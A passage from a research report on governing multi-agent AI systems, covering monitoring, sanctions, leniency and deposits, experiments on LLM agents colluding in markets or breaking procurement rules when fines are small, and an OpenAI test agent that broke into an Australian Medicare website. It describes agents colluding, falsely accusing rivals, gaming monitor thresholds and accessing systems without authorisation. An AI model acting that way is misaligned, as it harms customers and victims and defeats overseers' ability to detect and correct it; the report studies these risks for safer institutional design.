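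The proofs apply to very large systems, but in simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens settled close to the predicted one after about five rounds per agent, even from an extreme starting point. Newcomers start with no tokens, so an agent gains nothing by spending its tokens, leaving and coming back under a new name. Choosing monitors at random also limits collusion. Two agents might agree that one will submit bad posts for the other to find, but they can't arrange for the partner to be the monitor. Agents could also agree to overlook each other's violations. If a large group does this, the operator can assign several monitors to each post and accept it only if all of them approve.

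These results depend on anyone being able to confirm a violation almost instantly once a monitor has found it. A monitor that makes a false accusation therefore earns nothing. Such checks work for a copied image or a payment over a limit, but not for a misleading advertisement, where the checker may be wrong. The scheme also covers only norms that forbid single actions, not promises that an agent keeps or breaks over many steps. It was designed for agents that calculate their expected earnings, which language models don't do reliably.

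Random assignment could still help with the false reports that Ye and Steinhardt observed. Their agents chose whom to accuse, so they could target competitors. If the operator assigned each agent in a market of 64 one other agent to review, the chance of drawing a particular competitor would be 1 in 63. A malicious reviewer could still accuse the agent it drew, since any removal may help it, but it could no longer file dozens of reports per round. Ye and Steinhardt suggest making random peer reviews compulsory for agents that want to stay on the platform, but they have not tested this and warn that it could be open to new kinds of abuse.

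### Leniency for the first to confess

When agents collude secretly, the best witnesses are often the colluders. Competition authorities encourage cartel members to come forward by offering immunity to the first company that confesses. Idowu and colleagues describe a cartel of truck manufacturers that the European Commission fined a total of €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion and paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Members that cooperated after MAN received smaller reductions.

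Leniency works by making colluders distrust each other. Suppose two agents can each gain 10 by colluding and would each lose 72 if excluded, as in the running example. If the institution detects collusion only 10% of the time, the expected penalty is 7.2, which is less than the gain. Now suppose the operator lets the first agent to confess keep its access if it gives up its gain, and excludes the other. An agent then expects to do better by confessing than by staying silent if it thinks there is more than about a 4% chance that its partner will confess. Each agent knows that the other faces the same choice, so they may never start colluding.

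Idowu and colleagues propose adapting this to AI agents, with larger benefits for earlier and more complete disclosures. They also describe a rule by Banerjee for agents that set prices. The platform guarantees the revenue of the first seller to abandon a high collusive price, but pays only if the others retaliate by cutting their prices. In theory, the guarantee makes agents abandon the collusion, so the platform never pays. The proposals for leniency between language-model agents remain untested.

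An agent that confesses to collusion also accuses the agents it colluded with. It could falsely confess to colluding with a competitor, keep its own access through leniency and get the competitor excluded. The confession may look more credible than an ordinary report because the agent appears to be incriminating itself. Idowu and colleagues warn of false reports against competitors and point out that an AI agent's evidence may be hard to verify, especially if it consists of summaries or internal representations. Agents might also take turns colluding and confessing to collect rewards. Some might collude without representing the arrangement internally, and so have nothing to confess.

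A deposit can discourage false confessions. In *Breaking the Secret* (2026), a colluding agent reports anonymously, supplies encrypted evidence and puts down a deposit. Anonymity protects it from retaliation by the other colluders. If the operator confirms the collusion, a program automatically pays the agent a reward. An agent must report planned collusion before the group carries it out, or the report is invalid.

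Whether a deposit works depends on how accurately the operator checks confessions. Suppose an agent that confesses falsely would gain 40 from a competitor's exclusion and 5 as a reward if the operator accepted its confession, and would lose its deposit if the operator rejected it. If the operator accepts 10% of false confessions, a deposit of 5 makes lying unprofitable. An honest agent that gains only the reward, and whose confession has an 80% chance of acceptance, still gains 3 on average. If the operator accepts 30% of false confessions, the deposit has to be about 19, and the honest agent's average gain falls to about 0.1. The operator then can't deter false confessions without discouraging most honest ones, so it would need independent evidence, such as its own logs of the colluders' messages and payments, before excluding anyone.

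## Do language-model agents behave better when rules are enforced?

Deposits, leniency and the threat of exclusion work only on agents that respond to penalties. Several experiments have tested whether language-model agents do, but a drop in violations does not prove it, because enforcement can also reduce violations by removing offenders without changing how any agent behaves. Unlike removal, deterrence also restrains some agents that the operator would not have caught.

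Ye and Steinhardt did not measure deterrence. To do that, researchers have to keep offenders in the environment and see whether their behavior changes, or look at how agents behave before anyone has punished them.

### Fining firms that divide a market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested enforcement in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, could make two products. The agents couldn't message each other, but each saw the quantities, prices and profits from up to 30 past rounds and kept notes on its strategy. Each agent had instructions to maximise its firm's long-run profit.

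Lin and colleagues had found in earlier experiments that language-model firms in such a market often divide it, each taking one product, without being told to collude. To see why this is tempting, suppose firm 1 makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, firm 2 has the opposite costs, and each product's price is $100 minus the total quantity produced.

| | Units of the firm's cheaper product | Units of its other product | Price | Profit per firm |
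|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firms compete | 23.3 | 13.3 | $63.3 | $722 |
| The firms divide the market | 30 | 0 | $70 | $900 |

Each firm earns $178 more per round by dividing the market. Either could earn another $100 in a single round by selling a few units of the other's product, so the division lasts only while neither does this.

The institution in the experiment was based on a governance graph, a public, machine-readable file that lists the states a firm can be in, the permitted moves between them, the evidence needed for each move, and the consequences.

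| State | How a firm gets there | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Starting state | None | |
| Warning | Signs of collusion | A public notice | The warning expires |
| Fined | Signs persist after a warning | Loses 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 | Several clean rounds, or a credit |
| Suspended | Persistent coordination | Produces nothing for a fixed time, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |
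| Credited | Spends a credit earned by two clean rounds | A lower fine and a short period of rehabilitation | Returns to Active |

A program called the Oracle searches the public market data for evidence, using fixed thresholds and no language model. It looks for firms that change their output in the same direction at the same time, quantities that stay unusually similar for several rounds, one firm's dominance of a product, and specialisation in one product. When it finds enough evidence, it opens a case. A second program, the Controller, then carries out the move the rules prescribe, and can't impose a penalty that isn't in the graph.

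The Controller writes each case, the evidence and every move it makes or blocks to an append-only log. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the governance graph, so an auditor can tell which version of the rules was in force. Before every round, each firm receives a notice with its own status, the other firm's status and advice on how to regain good standing.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this regime with two others. In one, the firms had no rules. In the other, their prompts prohibited colluding, dividing the market or restricting output and warned that their decisions "may be monitored", but firms that ignored the prohibition faced no consequences. Three of the six model combinations used the same model for both firms (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the other three paired two of these models. Each combination played 15 runs under each regime, for 90 runs per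 regime.

The researchers measured collusion by its effect on the market, using two measures. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares for a product. It is 0.5 when two firms share the market equally and 1 when one firm has all of it. The second measure is how strongly each firm specialises. The researchers compared both with their levels under competition to assign a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). In the example, the index is 0.54 under competition, so a complete division of the market raises it by 86%, enough for tier 4.

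| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average tier by 1.28 compared with no rules and by 1.20 compared with the prohibition. Both effects are large, at 1.28 and 1.21 times the typical spread between runs (Cohen's d). Runs with the same models are not fully independent, so it is safer to treat each of the six combinations as one observation. This gives a rough 95% interval of 0.9 to 1.7 tiers for the reduction compared with no rules. All six combinations improved, which gives p = 0.03, the lowest value the researchers' test can produce with six observations.

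The written prohibition had no consistent effect. It lowered the average tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, but GPT-5 Mini's average rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

### What changed the firms' behaviour?

Suspensions explain very little of this result. The Controller suspended firms only 12 times in 90 runs and refused another 244 requests for suspension because the firms hadn't coordinated for long enough. In a market with two firms, suspending one would also leave the other with a monopoly. Fines don't themselves change how much anyone produces, so the agents must have chosen different quantities.

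The threat of penalties alone wasn't enough, though. The Controller acted at least once in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines in total. The first sanction took effect around round 5 on average. Most firms therefore triggered the Oracle even though they had read about possible penalties from the start, and any improvement came largely after they had experienced enforcement.

The fines were large enough to make dividing the market unprofitable. In the example, 35% of a $900 profit is $315, compared with a gain of $178 from dividing the market. A firm that faces this fine in more than 56% of rounds would do better to compete. At the 100% rate, a fine in one round out of five is enough. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the same reasoning in their condition for deterrence,

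pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that evidence leads to a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction and Δπ is the gain per round from colluding. This is a simplified version of the compliance condition for exclusion. It counts only one round's gain, so it is too lenient if firms collude for several rounds before the first sanction.

But the firms may also have responded to advice. Their notices included an instruction to diversify across products and a count of the clean rounds they still needed. Firms under the written prohibition got the same text every round, with no feedback on their behaviour. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the fines from that of the advice. The experiment therefore shows that the enforcement regime worked as a whole, but not whether the fines were necessary.

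The outcome measures are also close to the signals that the Oracle checks, so firms could do well on both without competing. Suppose the two firms in the example each cut production of both products by 18%. The price rises to $70, the same as under a divided market, and each firm's profit rises from $722 to $791. Market shares and specialisation don't change, so the run would count as tier 0. The written prohibition banned this kind of output restriction, but the collusion tier doesn't measure it. Profits did fall under enforcement, but the fines themselves may account for part of the fall.

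The false-positive rate is also unknown. Of the 43 enforced runs that ended in tier 1, the mildest tier that occurred, at least 34 involved a warning or a penalty. The institution may have corrected these firms early or punished some that were already competing.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose the fines, credits and thresholds after pilot runs in the same kind of market, then fixed the rules and collected new data, so the results don't just reflect the tuning runs. They show only that a carefully tuned institution can change behaviour when violations can be detected from a few numbers. Judging whether an advertisement is misleading is much harder. The researchers also acknowledge that their two-firm market leaves out contracts, private information and new entrants, and that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

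### Fines smaller than the gain

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) found that a fine can make agents less likely to comply. They tested twelve models as "Penny", a purchasing chatbot in a simulated company. An employee asks Penny which of five vendors to use for an order of toner cartridges. The cheapest vendor charges $2,800, and the cheapest one with the required environmental certificate charges $5,200. The uncertified vendors are also better on quality and delivery.

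A company therefore saves $2,400 by breaking the rule. The prompt described one of three fines or mentioned none.

| Fine | Amount | Chance of an audit, as described in the prompt | Audit probability above which compliance is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $2,400 | Unlikely | Never cheaper |
| Medium | $4,800 | Possible | 50% |
| Large | $7,200 | Likely | 33% |

The researchers ran each case 25 times, so individual percentages could be off by up to about 20 points. When the prompt said the regulation required certified vendors but mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always complied, and the other two complied in 96% and 83% of cases. The small fine reduced compliance to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for Gemma 4 31B. With the large fine, Gemini again complied every time.

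The prompt's wording also mattered. When the prompt stated only that a regulation existed, adding the small fine lowered compliance from 93% to 40% for Kimi K2.5, from 71% to 20% for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 60% to 8% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which daycare centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. A simpler explanation for the chatbots' behaviour is that an agent that knows only that a rule exists can't exclude a severe penalty, while an agent that reads about an unlikely $2,400 fine learns that the expected penalty is small. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't separate the effect of a low fine from that of an unlikely audit, because the small-fine prompt included both.

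For models that react this way, Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of the fine out of the prompt. A company can do this with its own chatbot, but the operator of a shared environment probably can't keep its penalties secret for long, because agents can see what happens to others. The operator would do better to set penalties that exceed the gain from breaking the rules.

When the prompt added that another company had paid a fine, compliance under the small fine rose from 8% to 92% for Grok and from 12% to 80% for Gemini. Compliance fell when the prompt said that another company had escaped an audit. Similarly, the converts in the DeepMind swarm cheated after they saw others go unpunished.

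Pressure from the agent's own side could cancel all of these effects. When the employee said the order was urgent, and the prompt described the regulation neutrally and mentioned the small fine, no model complied in more than 9% of cases. Adding an instruction to follow the law whatever the user asked brought Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100%, but no other model exceeded 45%. A manager's blanket permission to choose any vendor reduced compliance to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine. An operator therefore can't rely on an agent to weigh the penalty properly if the agent's deployer keeps telling it to hurry, which is another reason to hold deployers responsible.

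The experiment measures only the response to a threat, since nobody removed an agent or collected a fine. It therefore isolates the effect of telling agents about penalties. But each agent made only one hypothetical decision, or two if the employee pushed back, and its company would have paid the fine. Unlike the firms in the Cournot market, the agents had no chance to learn from experience.

### Cooperation by reward

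Agents can also enforce norms themselves, at their own expense. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, using a public goods game, where each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose to join either a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't. Each group's pot was increased by 60% and split equally among all its members.

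If all seven agents join one group, a contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the agent that gave it, so each agent earns most by contributing nothing while the others contribute everything. In the group with sanctions, members can use a second allowance of 20 tokens to reward or punish one another. A reward token gives the recipient one token, and a punishment token takes away three. With full cooperation and no punishment, each agent ends a round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributes.

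The table gives the results for five of the nine model settings and for people in an earlier experiment with a similar design.

| | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
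| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, cooperate less than traditional models. The o1-mini agents contributed at most 5 tokens in 69% of their decisions. One o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions explained that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff because nothing there enforced cooperation.

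The experiment is less informative about enforcement. Agents could always choose the group with sanctions, so the experiment didn't include comparison games in which sanctions were unavailable. Cooperative models tended to choose that group, but perhaps because they were already inclined to cooperate. They also hardly ever punished anyone, so fear of actual punishment can't explain much of their behaviour, though the prospect of rewards might.

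Punishment lowered agents' earnings when they did use it. At their average contribution, the o3-mini agents on high reasoning would have earned about 47.5 tokens per round without punishment. They earned 37.0, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. Rewards only move tokens between agents, while each token spent on punishment destroys four, including itself. The shortfall therefore implies that each agent bought about 2.6 punishment tokens per round. This result comes from a single run, because the model was expensive to use, but it illustrates why an operator judging an institution should check whether its members are better off, as well as counting violations or contributions.

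### Punishment in a shared fishery

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) simulated a fish stock that ten agents could exhaust. Agents had to catch enough to survive, but the stock regrew slowly if too few fish were left. The group set a limit on each agent's catch, and an agent could give up some of its own resources to punish another that it found exceeding the limit.

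The researchers first tested agents that followed simple mathematical rules. These agents ran down the fish stock faster when the researchers switched punishment off after 15 rounds than when punishment continued. Agents sometimes copied others that had earned more, and punishment made overfishing less profitable, so fewer agents copied it. Punishment could also remove an agent, because one whose savings fell below zero starved. The agents didn't anticipate punishment, so these effects weren't deterrence in the usual sense.

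The language-model agents in the second part of the study could always punish one another. Gupta and colleagues instead removed information about how more successful agents behaved, a vote in which the group chose a common norm, or both. Societies with neither lasted an average of 16.2 rounds before the stock collapsed or an agent starved. Societies with only the vote lasted an average of 27.1 rounds, and those with only the information lasted 17.6. Each condition had ten runs of at most 50 rounds.

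A shared norm therefore seems to help language-model agents, at least when they can punish violations. The experiment doesn't show whether a norm would help without punishment. Following a bad norm didn't help, though. Some groups of smaller models that started with altruistic norms caught too little and starved.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect of penalty size. Groups of eight agents started with assigned strategies, such as defecting or punishing defectors, and could switch over time. When the researchers didn't specify how much an offender would lose when punished, defectors had taken over by the second iteration. With high enough penalties, all the agents moved to cooperative strategies. But the agents followed their strategies closely, so the result may reflect the design of those strategies more than language models' own response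 to penalties.

### Why do the results conflict?

The size of the penalty probably explains the sharpest conflict between the studies. In the Cournot market, even the lowest fine exceeded the gain from a round of collusion in the worked example, and firms saw the Controller impose it. In the procurement study, the small fine only equalled the gain, and an audit was unlikely. Agents that compare costs and benefits would comply in the first case and not in the second. The Grok models fit this pattern. Grok-4 Fast had the lowest average collusion tier under enforcement in the Cournot market, while the later Grok 4.1 Fast complied in only 8% of procurement cases when the prompt just stated that a regulation existed and mentioned the small fine. But Grok 4.1 Fast always complied under the same fine when the prompt worded the rule as a requirement, so the size of the penalty isn't the whole explanation.

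Results for reasoning models are also mixed. In the public goods game, they did worse than traditional models. But DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, kept the fishery going longer than any other model when fish regrew quickly. In the procurement study, GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, was among the most compliant models.

Careful calculation favours different behaviour in different games. In the public goods game, a contributor always gets back less than it puts in, so an agent that works out its own best move in a single round will contribute nothing. In the fishery, an agent that helps exhaust the stock will later starve, so an agent that plans ahead has reason to catch less. A model's behaviour in one game may also predict little about its behaviour in another. Llama-3.3-70B contributed more than any other model to the public good, but it was among the models whose fisheries collapsed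 early when fish regrew slowly.

Still, compliance differs between models given identical prompts. Under a firmly worded rule and a small fine, it ranged from 34% to 100% across the twelve procurement models. Okamoto and colleagues attribute the difference to training, contrasting three safety-trained general assistants with nine models trained mainly for agentic tasks. Their grouping is debatable, since the second group includes Gemma 4 and Mistral Small, which they list in their own table as general instruction-following models. They accept that they can't establish the cause without access to the training procedures.

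No experiment has yet varied the model, the game and the penalty together, so we don't know how much each affects the agents' behavior. The public goods results also come from models tested in early 2025, which companies have since replaced with much more capable ones.

### Can institutions replace well-aligned models?

Model-level alignment means training a model to behave as people intend. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical companion to the Cournot study, argues that this is not enough, for three reasons. A model may learn a different goal from the one its developers intended. It may treat safety rules as obstacles when they conflict with its goal. And agents that each pass their tests may still collude when they interact. The paper therefore proposes to complement training by making good behaviour the most profitable choice, whatever the agents'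 goals.

In their Cournot study, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that agents don't need to accept a norm to comply with it, because even purely selfish agents will comply if the penalties are right. One pattern in their data supports this. It mattered less which model ran the firms once violations had consequences. The average collusion tier of the six model combinations ranged from 2.80 to 3.60 without rules, from 2.40 to 3.60 under the written prohibition, and from 1.53 to 2.07 under enforcement.

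*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (2026), a position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues for the AI4GOOD workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, recommends testing the "model-in-institution", which means evaluating the same models under different rules, group compositions and ways of enforcing norms. Agents already share limited resources such as computing power, databases and open-source code, and each agent can behave acceptably while the group overuses a resource or its members leave the maintenance to others.

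The position paper warns of punishment cascades, where one sanction leads to another, and does not call for more punishment. It argues that sanctions help only if they are legitimate, proportionate, reversible and understandable to the agents. The o3-mini agents' losses in the public goods game show why this concern is reasonable. The paper proposes a research agenda but does not show that such institutions work.

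Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested whether a system's reliability comes from its agents or its institution. They built a simulated mining settlement in which five agents had duties such as drawing water and hauling ore. A central program checked every attempted action against the actual state of the settlement. It either accepted the action and recorded it permanently, or refused it and gave a reason.

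The researchers then kept these rules fixed and changed the agents. They disabled parts of the agents' software, shut agents down in the middle of tasks, fed them false information and replaced them with a language model. Performance changed greatly. For example, removing the filter on what agents remembered cut accepted actions from about 17 to 6 in a simulated week. But the program never accepted the same work twice or a false claim that a duty was complete. It also rejected all 5,455 invalid actions that agents attempted because of the false information.

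In another set of experiments, Marsden and colleagues kept the agents fixed and changed how the institution investigated sabotage. Without a rule that recorded how warning signs had changed, 44 of 107 verdicts blamed the wrong cause and an innocent party. With the rule, only 4 did. Better agents might not have made up for the missing rule.

These results are strong evidence for regimentation, where the environment makes a violation impossible. They are weaker evidence about sanctions, because the program didn't need to deter anyone. It could check each action against a complete record of the simulated world, which the operator of a real marketplace doesn't have. The language model also made 2,581 claims to have completed a duty, and all of them were true, so we can't tell from its runs whether the program would have rejected a false one. Marsden and colleagues stress that they didn't test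 a capable agent searching for a way around the institution.

The main objection to relying on institutions is that capable models could evade monitoring. Pierucci and colleagues doubt training partly because such models can deceive their evaluators, recognise tests and send hidden signals. Models can use the same abilities against a monitoring program. A firm that learns the Oracle's thresholds could restrict output in the way described above, and a more capable model is more likely to find such a strategy. Publishing the rules makes penalties predictable and easier to challenge, but it also makes loopholes easier to find.

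Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose to search for these loopholes systematically and revise the governance graph whenever they find one. They also suggest training models on the institution's decisions, so that agents learn from its warnings, fines and credits. Neither idea has been properly tested. Training could backfire if the monitor misses some violations, because the model would then learn that those violations benefit it.

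Even perfect monitoring deters a selfish agent only if the agent has enough to lose. In the running example, permanent exclusion deters gains of up to 72 if the institution catches every violation. An agent that could gain 100 would still cheat once and accept exclusion. The operator can demand a larger deposit or block the most dangerous actions in advance, but it has to foresee them. If it doesn't foresee a violation and can't punish it heavily enough, it depends on agents that wouldn't commit the violation even without a penalty.

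## Who should run the institution, and who checks it?

An operator that can read every message and exclude any agent has a lot of power over the businesses that depend on its environment. It doesn't have to hold all of that power. Companies could enforce rules on each other through contracts, set up an industry registry, or leave serious cases to a public authority.

| Holder | What it can see | What it can enforce | Conflict of interest |
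|---|---|---|---|
| Platform operator | Messages and tool calls that pass through its own services | Immediate suspension or exclusion, but only from its own environment | It earns fees from the agents it judges and may run agents that compete with them |
| Deployers, by contract | Their own agents' records, and whatever the others agree to share | Damages, arbitration and the end of the contract | Each judges its own agents, and all may profit from the same violation |
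| Industry registry | Identities, complaints and exclusions from many environments, but usually no messages | Removal from the register, if operators refuse unlisted agents | Its members pay for it and may want to keep newcomers out |
| Public authority | Whatever the law obliges companies to report or hand over | Fines, orders and prosecutions within its own territory | The government may be a customer of AI companies, a victim of their agents, or both |

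The operator is the obvious choice for everyday enforcement because it already has the records and can suspend an agent within minutes. But it can't see what the agent does elsewhere, and its business interests can bias it. It may tolerate violations by a deployer that pays it a lot in fees, or be too quick to exclude one that competes with its own agents.

Contracts work best between a few companies that know each other. If a buyer and a supplier both lose money when their agents misunderstand each other, both have a reason to investigate, but they have much less reason when only outsiders suffer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) notes that companies usually profit when their pricing agents collude, while customers pay the higher prices. It argues that the shared agreement therefore has to make monitoring compulsory for every participant. Sellers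 who write the agreement among themselves are unlikely to include such a clause.

A registry could help an operator recognise a deployer that another operator has excluded. Project NANDA at MIT is assembling one in which many institutions list agents along with reputation signals, such as how often they have caused incidents. Reid and colleagues warn that agents could collude to distort such scores, which depend on agents' reports about each other. Language models that summarise reputations also tend to give praise more weight than criticism.

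A public authority can penalise deployers that don't belong to any platform, and its fines can exceed any deposit. However, it acts slowly, its powers end at the border, and it learns of most violations only if somebody reports them.

None of these bodies has both the information and the independence to do the whole job, so it makes sense to divide the work among them. The operator could monitor messages and impose short suspensions, while an independent panel set up by contract decides on exclusions. The registry would confirm identities and pass on final decisions. The public authority would set minimum duties and penalise operators and deployers that neglect them. This arrangement is probably excessive for a small message board, but not for a marketplace that thousands of companies depend on.

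### An Australian framework for agents that cross company boundaries

The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, prepared *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in August 2026. The department paid for the work, but the document doesn't commit the government to any policy.

The framework has three tiers, based on how much common governance two interacting agents can rely on. Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents, as Google DeepMind did in its experiment. Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment and either agree on its rules among themselves or accept a platform's rules. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar agents on public infrastructure, and nobody can impose rules on all of them.

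An agent can leave its tier by accident. If a customer persuades a company's agent to move their conversation to an outside messaging service, the platform's rules no longer protect either side.

Under federated governance, the companies share two layers. The agreement layer contains their promises to each other, such as rules of conduct and ways to settle disputes. The infrastructure layer is their common technology, such as message formats, identity checks and logs. Each company remains responsible for its own agents. Prevention controls make a failure less likely, and recovery controls limit the damage after a failure begins.

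| Who acts | Prevention | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Each deployer | A person approves high-value deals | The deployer reviews its agents' messages and reasoning for signs of collusion |
| The agreement | Common definitions of terms such as "authorise payment" | Named arbitrators, periods for cancelling a deal and a joint plan for data leaks |
| The infrastructure | Quotas or prices for shared resources | Automatic pauses when many sellers' prices move together |

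The framework also includes assurance activities, which test whether the controls work, and foundational controls, such as shared identities and logs, which the other controls depend on.

In one of its examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiations, the company realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. The company could have prevented this by having the agent ask for confirmation before committing. A cooling-off period would have given the company time to cancel. Without either, the company has to go through the marketplace's dispute process, because it can't reverse a deal with another company on its own.

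Reid and colleagues acknowledge that many of their controls depend on things that don't exist yet. In open environments, for example, no widely trusted body issues identities to agents. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates. When a failure spreads across several platforms, no single operator can stop it, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for ordering a general halt. Companies also rarely share data on failures they discover internally. Some monitoring works only while agents reason in language people can read, and further training could change that.

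The framework covers deliberate abuse less fully. It leaves out failures where the people behind an agent break the agreement. It also treats a platform that runs its own agents as just another participant, so how to restrain an operator that competes with the agents it polices remains an open question.

The framework is also ahead of current practice. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connect agents on purpose, and most agents that deal with outsiders have narrow tasks and strict limits. The framework helps work out who could act on a given risk, but it doesn't rank the controls or measure how well they would work together.

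### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. In the framework's terms, this was an open environment, with no operator watching both the agent and the website.

The agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It got the server to carry out instructions without an account or password, then read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

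The table combines the dates in that account with those in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the website | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | 0 |
| OpenAI discovers the breach | August 11 | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | September 10 | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | September 15 | 89 |
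| The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | About September 19 | About 93 |

OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed a public inbox for security tips, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The delay was risky because the vulnerability still existed in mid-September, so anyone else who found it could have used it.

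OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they can currently choose whether to disclose incidents like the OpenAI breach, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Both said they would welcome a legal duty to report them.

A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of discovery, Services Australia would have been told by August 14, 27 days earlier than it was. But 54 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, and the government's own systems hadn't detected it either. Shortening that part requires better monitoring by the company, the website or both. A reporting rule should also specify who receives the notice, so that an urgent warning doesn't end up in a general inbox.

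### What the law requires

Australia has announced new rules but has not yet passed them. On November 10, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one of them, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this doesn't create a duty or set a start date. The government also plans a regulator that can evaluate models independently and impose heavy penalties. It intends to put a bill to parliament in 2027.

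The review illustrates a public authority's conflict of interest. Services Australia helped carry out the review, though it had itself overlooked OpenAI's email for a day and a half. Bot Mutiny reports that the government released the recommendations but not the findings. Outsiders therefore can't judge how critically the government examined its own agencies.

A duty to report also has to make reporting the better choice for the company. If the authority would discover only one in ten hidden incidents, the penalty for hiding one has to be more than ten times the penalty for reporting it, or a company that cares only about money will stay silent. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a republished news report, suggests that Australia may give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. This would work much like leniency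 for colluders who confess.

The European Union's AI Act requires record-keeping only for high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Their providers and deployers must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

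An ordinary purchasing agent is not on the list. Even where the duty applies, a company can satisfy it by keeping its own logs, without sharing them with the other companies whose agents were involved. The Act also requires reports of serious incidents, but it defines these by consequences such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure, so an intrusion like the one in Australia might not count.

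Reid and colleagues describe only voluntary standards for agent identity in open environments. A company can give its own agents verifiable credentials, but it can't force the agents they meet to carry them. For now, an operator that wants records, identities and prompt reports from deployers mostly has to make them conditions of entry.

### Who gets to read the messages?

The most immediate objection to monitoring is that it exposes private and commercial information. An operator that reads purchasing agents' messages can learn what companies pay, who supplies them and what they plan to buy. The operator could use this information itself, and a thief or a government could obtain it.

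The operator can reduce the damage by deleting routine messages after a fixed time and keeping only those that belong to an open case. But a retention limit can destroy evidence. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach, so an operator that deleted its records after 30 days would have had nothing left to examine. The AI Act's six-month minimum would have been enough. The operator could set different limits for different records, for example keeping a message's sender, recipient and time longer than its text.

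The operator can also require an investigator to name the suspected violation, the agents and the dates before the system releases any messages. If the system logs every search, an auditor can later check whether the investigator was looking for a violation or browsing a competitor's contracts.

Sealed processing goes further by running the monitoring program in a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read. The program outputs only its flags. Deployers have to trust the hardware and verify which program is running on it. If a deployer disputes a flag, someone still has to read the relevant messages, so the operator must keep them encrypted until the appeal deadline passes.

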